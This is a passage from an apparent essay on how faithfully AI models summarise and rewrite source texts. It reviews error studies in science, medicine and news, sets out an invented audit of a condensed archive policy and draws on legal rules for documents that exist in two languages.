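GPT-5.4 wrote in its abstract that Claude's summaries were closest to the human ones, but in the paper GPT's were closest. Claude Opus 4.6 reported eight linguistic measures instead of seven. Qwen3.5 gave a range of 0.08 to 0.13 for one fact-checking method, though the paper reports only a combined range of 0.04 to 0.13 for four methods. The prompt had instructed every model to preserve quantities and add no claims.

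A support check should count all of these as errors if the checker compares the numbers and keeps track of which system each result belongs to. But one of the eight is doubtful. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that models inflate the scores for informativeness and faithfulness when they judge their own summaries. Liu and colleagues mark this as a reversed finding because they say the inflation affects coherence and conciseness. Yet in their results, letting models judge themselves reduced the human summaries' lead in faithfulness for all five models, and by more on average than for any other quality, so they may have misjudged this summary of their own paper.

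The gap in faithfulness between AI and human summaries was wider for longer documents. AI judges rated summaries of scientific papers on a five-point scale, and the human summaries scored 0.26 points higher for faithfulness on the shortest third of the papers and 0.57 points higher on the longest third.

### Medicine: inventions and omissions

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarize the records of 200 clinical trials, once each for doctors, patients and insurers, for a total of 1,800 summaries. Williams instructed the models to use only the record. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six qualities, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness.

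The summaries scored lowest by far on avoiding unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, and next lowest on factual accuracy, at 2.29. Coverage of the trial's main outcomes, which Williams scored separately, was therefore less of a problem than unsupported claims. Balance between good and bad results, the quality closest to emphasis, averaged 2.71. The models had less to omit than if they had summarized a full trial report, because they received a short record of seven fields that included the main outcomes.

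An entailment model also scored all 1,800 summaries. On the 51 that the annotator had read, its scores were almost uncorrelated with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). Williams explains that plausible inventions don't contradict the record and so can get normal scores. But the record doesn't entail them either, so a good entailment model should give them low scores. The small model used here may have been poor at the task, or 51 summaries scored by one person may be too few to show a correlation.

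This also weakens Williams's main result, that adding relevant research abstracts to the prompts raised the average entailment score by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even this small rise is statistically significant, but it can't show that the summaries contained less invented material, because the score did not track invention.

Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in medical summaries written by language models. Williams reports that 1.47% of the sentences contained an invention, and that the clinicians classed 44% of those as major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment. Asgari and colleagues counted omissions separately, at 3.45% of the sentences in the original consultations.

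### News: answers built from several articles

The largest study of news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), tested answers to questions, so the assistants chose their own sources. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025 they put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers.

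The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%. These include claims that the cited source does not support and answers with no source. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant did in more than 24%, so Gemini accounts for much of the overall figure. Accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with little difference between assistants. The journalists separately counted omissions of context that a non-expert would need, and found them in 14% of answers.

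Several errors in the report would be easy to miss without the source. Gemini said that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the ban applied to people who sell or supply them. ChatGPT wrote that police reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but the BBC article it cited said the new investigation began while his appeal was underway.

In another answer, Perplexity quoted a trade union leader as saying "drastic pay reductions" when she had said "savage pay cuts". The wording would be acceptable as a paraphrase, if a little mild, but words in quotation marks should be the speaker's own. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

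Checking whether the cited source supports the answer would also pass some answers that the journalists rightly faulted. In response to a question about bird flu, Copilot generated the claim that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. The article may well have supported the claim at the time, but the reader wanted to know about 2025.

The assistants were improving. In the BBC's part of the research, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, and the share with insufficient context fell from 22% to 13%. The comparison is rough because the questions changed and the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants the first time.

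More recent figures are harder to find. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), reporting on an EBU event in July 2026, still gave the figures from 2025. A test in August 2026 by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, measured whether AI answers were true rather than whether they were faithful to a source. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

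### How often do people make the same errors?

Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries that three GPT and DeepSeek models wrote of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists write for other doctors. The specialists' summaries contained generalized conclusions about as often as the original articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists' summaries.

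Press releases and news reports also exaggerate research findings. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) examined 462 press releases from leading British universities. About 40% gave more direct advice than the journal article did, and about a third made stronger claims about cause. Belem and colleagues cite other research, including later work by Sumner, in which about 30% of findings were exaggerated by the time they reached the public. Their own judge found changed certainty in 23.9% of published news reports of the findings in their study, compared with 46% to 70% for the three models in the table above. The comparison is rough because the journalists had more than one sentence to work from, but it suggests that models do more than copy the habits of science reporters.

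In medicine, the best-known baseline comes from human interpreters. *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (Flores and colleagues, 2003) analyzed recordings of 13 visits by Spanish-speaking families to a children's clinic and found 396 errors, about 31 per visit, 52% of which were omissions. Some of the interpreters had no training, and all had to work from speech they had heard once. A model that summarizes a transcript has the whole text, so it ought to omit less. Fox and colleagues compared clinicians' own notes with transcripts and found that the notes also left out a lot.

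People with enough time can still do better than models. Liu and colleagues suspected that their models had seen some of the published human summaries during training, so they paid 81 people to write 120 new ones without AI, with up to two hours for each. With these new summaries, the human lead in faithfulness grew on all five collections of documents. But few employers would pay for two hours of work on every summary, and for many documents the realistic alternative is a hurried human summary or none.

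### Counting errors and measuring harm

None of these rates can serve as a general error rate for AI summaries. Asgari and colleagues found inventions in 1.47% of sentences, while Williams's annotator found unsupported claims to be a serious fault in the average summary. These results differ partly because one counts sentences and the other rates whole summaries. If 1.47% of sentences contain an invention and these occur independently, about 36% of 30-sentence notes will have at least one. The models, the documents and the strictness of the annotators also differed, and nobody has had the same annotators apply one definition to science, news and medical summaries.

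The figures also become outdated quickly. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are among the newest models in these studies, and they already have successors. Newer models may make fewer errors, but Belem and colleagues found no consistent improvement from small to large models within the same family, so it would be unwise to assume that newer models will correctly convey how certain a source is.

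Few of the studies measured how errors affect readers. Asgari's clinicians judged whether a fabricated statement could have affected a patient's care, and Flores and colleagues judged the possible consequences of interpreters' errors in the same way. The EBU report cites a BBC survey in which 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors, but respondents were predicting their own reactions.

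Susan Berk-Seligson's experiments with mock jurors show how researchers could measure the effect directly. They could give some doctors the dulaglutide trial's original conclusion and others the summary, then ask both groups whether they would keep a 15-year-old on the drug for two years. If the second group said yes more often, a likely reason would be the missing "26 weeks", an omission that might never show up in a count of unsupported sentences.

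## How could one audit a model's rewriting of a document or instruction?

Published error rates help in choosing a model, but to tell whether a particular rewrite is safe to use, someone has to compare it with its source text. Suppose the company with the archive rule has expanded that rule into a four-page access policy, and a language model has condensed the policy into a one-page notice. The policy, the notice and their test results are invented. The policy contains background, reasons and 20 clauses that the company considers critical.

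| No. | Clause | What must not change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Contractor" means anyone who works in the archive but is not a company employee. | Defined term |
| 2 | "File" includes paper, film and digital records. | Defined term |
| 3 | "Copy" includes photographing a file or writing it out by hand. | Defined term |
| 4 | Contractors may enter the archive between 9:00 and 17:00. | Permission, numbers |
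| 5 | They must sign the register when they enter and leave. | Force, both occasions |
| 6 | They must not bring anyone else in. | Force |
| 7 | They must not copy any file unless the records officer has approved the copy in writing. | Force, who, "any", condition |
| 8 | An approval covers only the files it names. | What it covers |
| 9 | An approval expires after 14 days. | Number |
| 10 | The deputy may approve copies if the records officer has been away for more than two working days. | Who, condition, number |
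| 11 | Nobody may approve their own copying. | Who, force |
| 12 | Contractors must not take any file out of the archive. | Force, "any" |
| 13 | Clause 12 does not apply to files that the conservator has released for repair. | Exception |
| 14 | Contractors must not open personnel files. | Force, what it covers |
| 15 | They must reshelve each file on the day they use it. | Force, time limit |
| 16 | They must report a lost or damaged file to the records officer within 24 hours. | Who, number |
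| 17 | If the fire alarm sounds, they must leave at once without collecting any files. | Condition, force |
| 18 | The records officer may suspend a contractor's access for up to 30 days. | Who, number |
| 19 | A suspended contractor may appeal to the company secretary within 10 working days. | Permission, who, number |
| 20 | If a summary of this policy differs from the policy, the policy applies. | Which text governs |

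### From the brief to the tests

The auditor starts with the brief, which the records officer approves because the policy is the officer's own. The notice is for contractors, who get it on their first day and don't normally see the full policy, and for an AI assistant, which has it in its instructions and unlocks the archive's scanner on request. Both must be able to follow all 20 clauses from the notice alone. The model may change the tone and drop the policy's history, reasons and examples.

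The auditor should fill in the last column of the table before reading the notice, because someone who has already read it will tend to overlook the details it leaves out. A clause counts as kept only if the notice includes every detail listed for it, since omitting one can change the rule, as omitting "in writing" does in clause 7.

Each kind of detail needs its own test.

| Detail | Test | Result for the notice |
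|---|---|---|
| Who | Ask each text separately who may do what, and compare the answers | The deputy can approve copies whenever the records officer is away (clause 10) |
| Defined terms | Search for each term and flag any substitute | "Scan" has replaced "copy", and the definition is gone (clauses 3 and 7) |
| Directive force | Pair each "must", "must not" and "may" with its counterpart | No change |
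| Conditions and exceptions | Try one case just inside each limit and one just outside | The deputy's approval now counts on the first day of an absence (clause 10) |
| Numbers | List every number in both texts and check what it refers to | "14 days" is missing (clause 9), and "24 hours" has become "a day" (clause 16) |

Ordinary software can do the searches. An LLM judge can answer the questions if the auditor has first planted errors of each kind and confirmed that the judge catches them.

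The auditor then checks support and completeness separately. To check support, the auditor looks in the policy for each of the notice's 19 statements. Two are unsupported: that the deputy can approve copies whenever the records officer is away, and that contractors who are unsure should ask at the front desk. Support is 17/19, or 89%. To check completeness, the auditor looks in the notice for each of the policy's 20 clauses. Clauses 3 and 9 are missing, and clauses 7 and 10 have each lost a protected detail. That leaves 16 clauses intact, or 15 if "within a day" is too vague for clause 16.

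Both checks catch only the change to clause 10. The notice's "Do not scan any file unless the records officer has approved it in writing" passes the support check because scanning is a kind of copying, but a contractor with a phone would conclude that photographs are allowed. The completeness check misses the advice about the front desk because it corresponds to no clause.

### Testing the assistant and asking people

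Because one of the readers is a model, the auditor can also test what that reader does. The table shows how often the assistant unlocks the scanner in 100 runs of each request. The auditor wrote the harmless rewording by hand as a baseline.

| Request | Should it unlock? | Full policy | Harmless rewording | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 days old | Yes | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| Approval 20 days old | No | 3 | 4 | 96 |
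| Deputy's approval on the first day of an absence | No | 6 | 8 | 91 |

The first request is included so that an assistant that refuses everyone doesn't pass. The other two show that the losses in clauses 9 and 10 change what the assistant does. But the test can't show the effect of replacing "copy" with "scan", because this assistant controls only a scanner. To check that, the auditor could ask a few people who have read only the notice whether they may photograph a file.

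Two human reviewers separately judge each of the two doubtful cases. They see both texts but not the LLM judge's verdict. If they disagree about what the policy means, the records officer decides. Here the officer rules that "within a day" is too vague, because a contractor who damages a file on Friday afternoon might wait until Monday. This makes completeness 15/20, or 75%. The officer also wants the advice about the front desk removed, because the staff there have no authority over files and a contractor might take their answer as permission.

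The last step is to record how serious each change is. ISO's *Translation services* (2022), a draft international standard for evaluating translations, has the same severity levels as MQM and ties them to the text's purpose. A major error might prevent the text from fulfilling its purpose, while a critical error definitely prevents it.

| Change | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Scan" for "copy" (clauses 3 and 7) | Critical | Contractors will think they can photograph files |
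| No expiry date (clause 9) | Critical | The assistant accepts old approvals |
| No two-day condition (clause 10) | Critical | The deputy can approve copies while the records officer is at lunch |
| "Within a day" (clause 16) | Major | Some contractors may report damage late |
| Advice to ask at the front desk | Major | Some contractors may act on a spoken answer |

The notice fails. The company could ask the model to correct it, but the model would regenerate the whole text and might introduce errors into clauses that were right. It would be safer to paste in the policy's own wording for the five clauses, delete the advice about the front desk, and rerun the tests.

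### What 98% per clause adds up to

A model that keeps each clause 98% of the time may sound reliable enough for this job. If the losses are independent, though, the probability that all 20 clauses survive is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

so about one notice in three would lose at least one critical clause. For 95% of notices to come through intact, each clause would have to survive about 99.74% of the time.

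Losses are probably not independent, because a model that skips a paragraph drops several clauses together. If all 20 clauses were always lost together, 98% of notices would be intact. If no notice lost more than one clause, 20 × 2% = 40% would have a loss and 60% would be intact. The true share of intact notices is between 60% and 98%, and the auditor can find it only by counting the intact notices.

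An average over clauses doesn't show how many notices are unsafe. Suppose the model condenses 300 policies of 20 clauses each into notices and loses 30 of the 6,000 clauses. The average survival rate is 99.5% whether the losses make 30 notices unsafe or only two.

An average over one text can hide a critical error, as it did with the eight units of the archive rule. A notice that turned clause 7 into "They may copy any file" and kept everything else would score 95%. When a score divides penalties by length, as MQM's does, the same error also counts for less in a longer text. A 400-word notice with one critical error scores about 94, and a 4,000-word handbook with the same error scores 99.4. A text with even one critical error should therefore fail, whatever its score.

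Auditing one notice shows little about the next one. If the company wants the model to condense policies without a full check each time, it has to audit a random sample. Suppose the auditor checks 300 rewrites and finds no critical loss. If a fraction p of all rewrites had a critical loss, the probability of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is about 0.049, so a rate above 1% would produce this result less than 5% of the time, and 1% is called the 95% upper confidence bound. With no losses in n rewrites, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 rewrites.

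This calculation holds only if the auditor notices every loss. If the auditor catches only a share s of them, the bound rises to about 3/(n × s). If s were 36.9%, as with Fox and colleagues' best method for clinical notes, finding no losses in a sample of 300 would show only that the loss rate is probably below 2.7%. The auditor can estimate s by planting losses in some of the rewrites and measuring the share that the check catches.

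The bound also holds only for the conditions the auditor sampled. The auditor needs a new sample if the model or prompt changes, or if the policy is much longer. Even under the same conditions, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 100 unsafe notices in every 10,000.

### Which text governs when the two differ?

Suppose a contractor photographs a file before anyone corrects the notice, and defends this by pointing out that the notice bans only scanning. Someone has to decide which text states the rule. Courts face a similar problem with treaties and statutes that exist in several languages.

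Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), if the parties have authenticated a treaty in several languages, each text has equal authority unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one prevails. A translation into any other language counts as authentic only if the treaty provides for this or the parties agree to it. Interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in every authentic text. If they find a difference in meaning that the ordinary methods of interpretation don't remove, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's object and purpose.

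Canada enacts its federal statutes in English and French, and both versions are equally authoritative. When they diverge, courts look for a shared meaning, which is easier when only one version is ambiguous. A Canadian law once made it an offence to possess an instrument "for house-breaking", which could mean an instrument designed for house-breaking or any instrument capable of it. The French version clearly had the second meaning, so that was the shared meaning.

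The Supreme Court of Canada decided a harder case in *R. v. Daoust (C.) et al* (2004). The owner and the manager of a pawn shop had bought goods they believed were stolen from an undercover officer, and prosecutors charged them with laundering the proceeds of crime. The English and French versions of the offence listed the same acts, such as sending, altering or transferring possession of property, but the English added "or otherwise deals with". The court concluded from the law's history that Parliament had intended the broader English rule. It applied the narrower French list anyway, because that was the meaning common to both versions, and held that judges could not rewrite a clearly drafted text to repair Parliament's mistake. It also held that the person who "transfers the possession of" goods is the one who hands them over, so the buyers had not committed the offence, and it upheld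 their acquittals.

The Canadian law professor Ruth Sullivan, in *Some Problems with the Shared Meaning Rule as Formulated in R v Daoust*, agrees with the outcome of *Daoust* but not its reasoning. In her view, overlap between a broad rule and a narrow one isn't evidence that the legislature meant the narrow one. She gives the example of a tariff on "lobster" in English and "homard" in French. English speakers use "lobster" for some clawless species, but a "homard" always has claws. Either reading fails some people who relied on a clear text. If the narrow meaning is applied, English-speaking fishers who invested in clawless lobsters lose protection they had good reason to expect. If the broad meaning is applied, French-speaking fishers who avoided those species have missed an opportunity.

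Sullivan would presume the shared meaning applies only when one version is ambiguous and the other is clear. When both are clear and they conflict, she would look at other evidence of the legislature's intent and make the state bear the consequences of its mistake. That usually favors a narrow reading of criminal laws and a broad reading of laws that confer benefits. She thinks the pawnbrokers deserved acquittal because a state that presents both versions as reliable can't fairly punish someone for relying on the narrower one. Salembier, in *Rethinking the Interpretation of Bilingual Legislation*, rejects the shared-meaning rule more broadly, partly because it poorly predicts how courts will decide.

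The broad English wording is still in the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985). The section's amendment history includes a 2005 change marked "(F)", which probably means Parliament amended only the French text. If so, Parliament corrected the faulty version instead of leaving courts to work around it.

This kind of reconciling does not suit a summary, because whatever the summary omitted would be removed from the rules. If the notice had equal authority with the policy, a court looking for their shared meaning would find only a ban on scanning, and contractors could photograph what they liked. Rendering B, which gives only the opening hours, would cancel the ban on copying altogether. The source should therefore normally prevail over a summary, as the authentic texts of a treaty prevail over an unofficial translation. Clause 20 makes this explicit. The company could still adopt the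 notice as an official text, but it should then draft and approve it as carefully as the policy.

Even if the policy governs, it would be unfair to suspend the contractor for following the only text they had received. Sullivan's argument about fairness applies here too, since the company handed out the notice and expected people to rely on it. The company can still tell the contractor to delete the photograph.

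A rule that the original text takes precedence over its summary may have no practical effect on an AI agent. After context compaction, the model often reads only the summary, so the summary determines what the agent does. For clause 20 to work, the scanner assistant needs access to the policy and an instruction to consult it in doubtful cases. A developer could also have the agent reread the original instruction before any action it can't undo.

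### What the translation standard recommends

Translators already have a published standard for comparing a rendering with its source. ISO's *Translation services* (2024), usually known as ISO 5060, covers human translation and machine translation, whether or not a person has edited the machine's output. It divides an evaluation into three phases:

- Before the evaluation, the people responsible settle the specifications, the types of error and their weights, the severity levels, and how to treat critical and repeated errors.
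- During the evaluation, an evaluator compares a sample with the source text, records errors on a scorecard, and arrives at an error score and a quality rating.
- Afterwards, the translator gets feedback, and there is a procedure for resolving disputes.

The error types follow MQM's main categories. Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality* lists seven: terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions, audience appropriateness, and design and markup. Balbo's *ISO 5060:2024* gives a single wrong number in a medical translation as an example of a critical error, because it could endanger patients.

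The standard offers guidance and sets no requirements, and Balbo points out that a translation company can't be certified against it. The 2022 draft recommended that evaluators have documented qualifications, such as a degree with significant training in translation and revision, or a degree in another subject plus the equivalent of two years' experience translating and revising.

Much of this applies to the archive notice. The ISO draft defines an error as a failure to meet the project's specifications, which serve the same purpose as a brief. Under that definition, the notice can leave out the policy's history, because the brief allows it, but omitting the 14-day limit is an error. The draft also treats "generally implied" expectations as requirements, so a client doesn't have to tell a translator not to invent things.

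But ISO 5060 covers only human evaluation of translations from one language into another. It excludes paraphrases and summaries within one language, as well as evaluation by LLM judges. A company could apply the standard's procedure to the notice, but couldn't accurately claim that the evaluation falls within the standard's scope.

### Does any AI standard cover rewriting?

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also have a specification for testing AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025), which adapts general software-testing standards and has testers choose their methods according to the risks. An auditor could cite this risk-based approach to justify most of the steps above, but the specification's stated scope covers AI systems in general and does not mention comparing a rewrite with its source.

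Two documents in preparation come closer. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute, describes a draft on evaluating language-processing systems. The draft covers numerical measures and other methods, and how to choose, apply and interpret them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* is the entry for a planned specification, 42119-8, on systems that answer text prompts with text, which would include any chatbot that summarizes a document. Singapore proposed it at an April 2026 meeting, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The specification's main methods are benchmarking (scoring systems on a fixed set of tasks) and red teaming (having testers try to provoke failures).

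The public descriptions of these three documents do not mention paraphrase, summarization or the preservation of instructions. Either draft could still include a suitable test in its final text. Until one does, a company that says it has audited its AI summaries "to a standard" should have to explain which properties it tested and how.

### Does the list already contain an interpretation?

A critic could object that the auditor has decided what the policy means before testing anything. For example, clause 12 forbids contractors to take any file out of the archive, and clause 2 counts digital records as files, but the policy doesn't make clear whether a contractor may email a digital record to a colleague outside. An auditor who turns this into a test question has to decide which answer is correct.

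Experts disagree about such questions even when they have the full text and plenty of time. The *Cambridge International Law Journal* (CILJ) describes three arbitrations under an investment treaty between Turkey and Turkmenistan. The tribunals had to decide whether investors must go to the local courts before starting arbitration. They compared the same equally authoritative English and Russian texts and reached three different conclusions. Martino argues in *Determining Indeterminacy* that Article 33 offers a "mere veneer of certainty" in such cases.

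The objection is correct, and it limits what an auditor can claim. The notice can pass or fail only against a particular list, so the auditor should publish the list with the verdict. Two people can also write lists separately and compare them. If a detail appears on only one list, the other person may have overlooked it, or the two may disagree about the policy. The records officer can settle many of those disagreements, an advantage treaty tribunals seldom have.

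If the officer can't or won't settle a point, the notice should leave it open. The auditor then requires the notice to keep the original wording, "take any file out of the archive". A notice with "carry any file out of the building" instead would fail, because that wording chooses one reading of an open question. Similarly, a summary of the Turkmenistan treaty stating that investors must go to court first would present one side's reading of a disputed point as settled.

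Even without a list, the audit would involve interpretation, because the model's rewrite already treats "scan" as an adequate substitute for "copy", a reading that nobody chose or recorded. With a list, the records officer at least has something specific to disagree with.

### When reading the source is cheaper

The other objection is that an audit takes longer than reading the policy. For a single reader this is nearly always true. Suppose the policy takes seven minutes to read, the notice takes two, and the audit takes five hours. Each contractor who reads the notice saves five minutes, so the company recovers the time only after 60 contractors have read it. If ten people a year use the archive, they should get the policy itself.

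Sampling takes more time but covers more documents. Checking 300 rewrites at half an hour each takes 150 hours, which the company recovers after 1,800 readings that save five minutes each. An organization that condenses thousands of documents for its staff could reach that number in a week, but a small office might never do so. An AI agent near the limit of its context window may be unable to reread its whole history, so the comparison is between auditing the summary and trusting it without checking it.

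A company can also make the audit much less work by giving the model less to rewrite. It can copy the critical clauses word for word, with the definitions and exceptions they depend on, and have the model condense only the background. An ordinary file-comparison program can then quickly confirm that every clause is intact, and people need to check only that the condensed background doesn't contradict the clauses. In the archive policy, the 20 clauses total about 220 words, so they would have fitted unchanged on the one-page notice.
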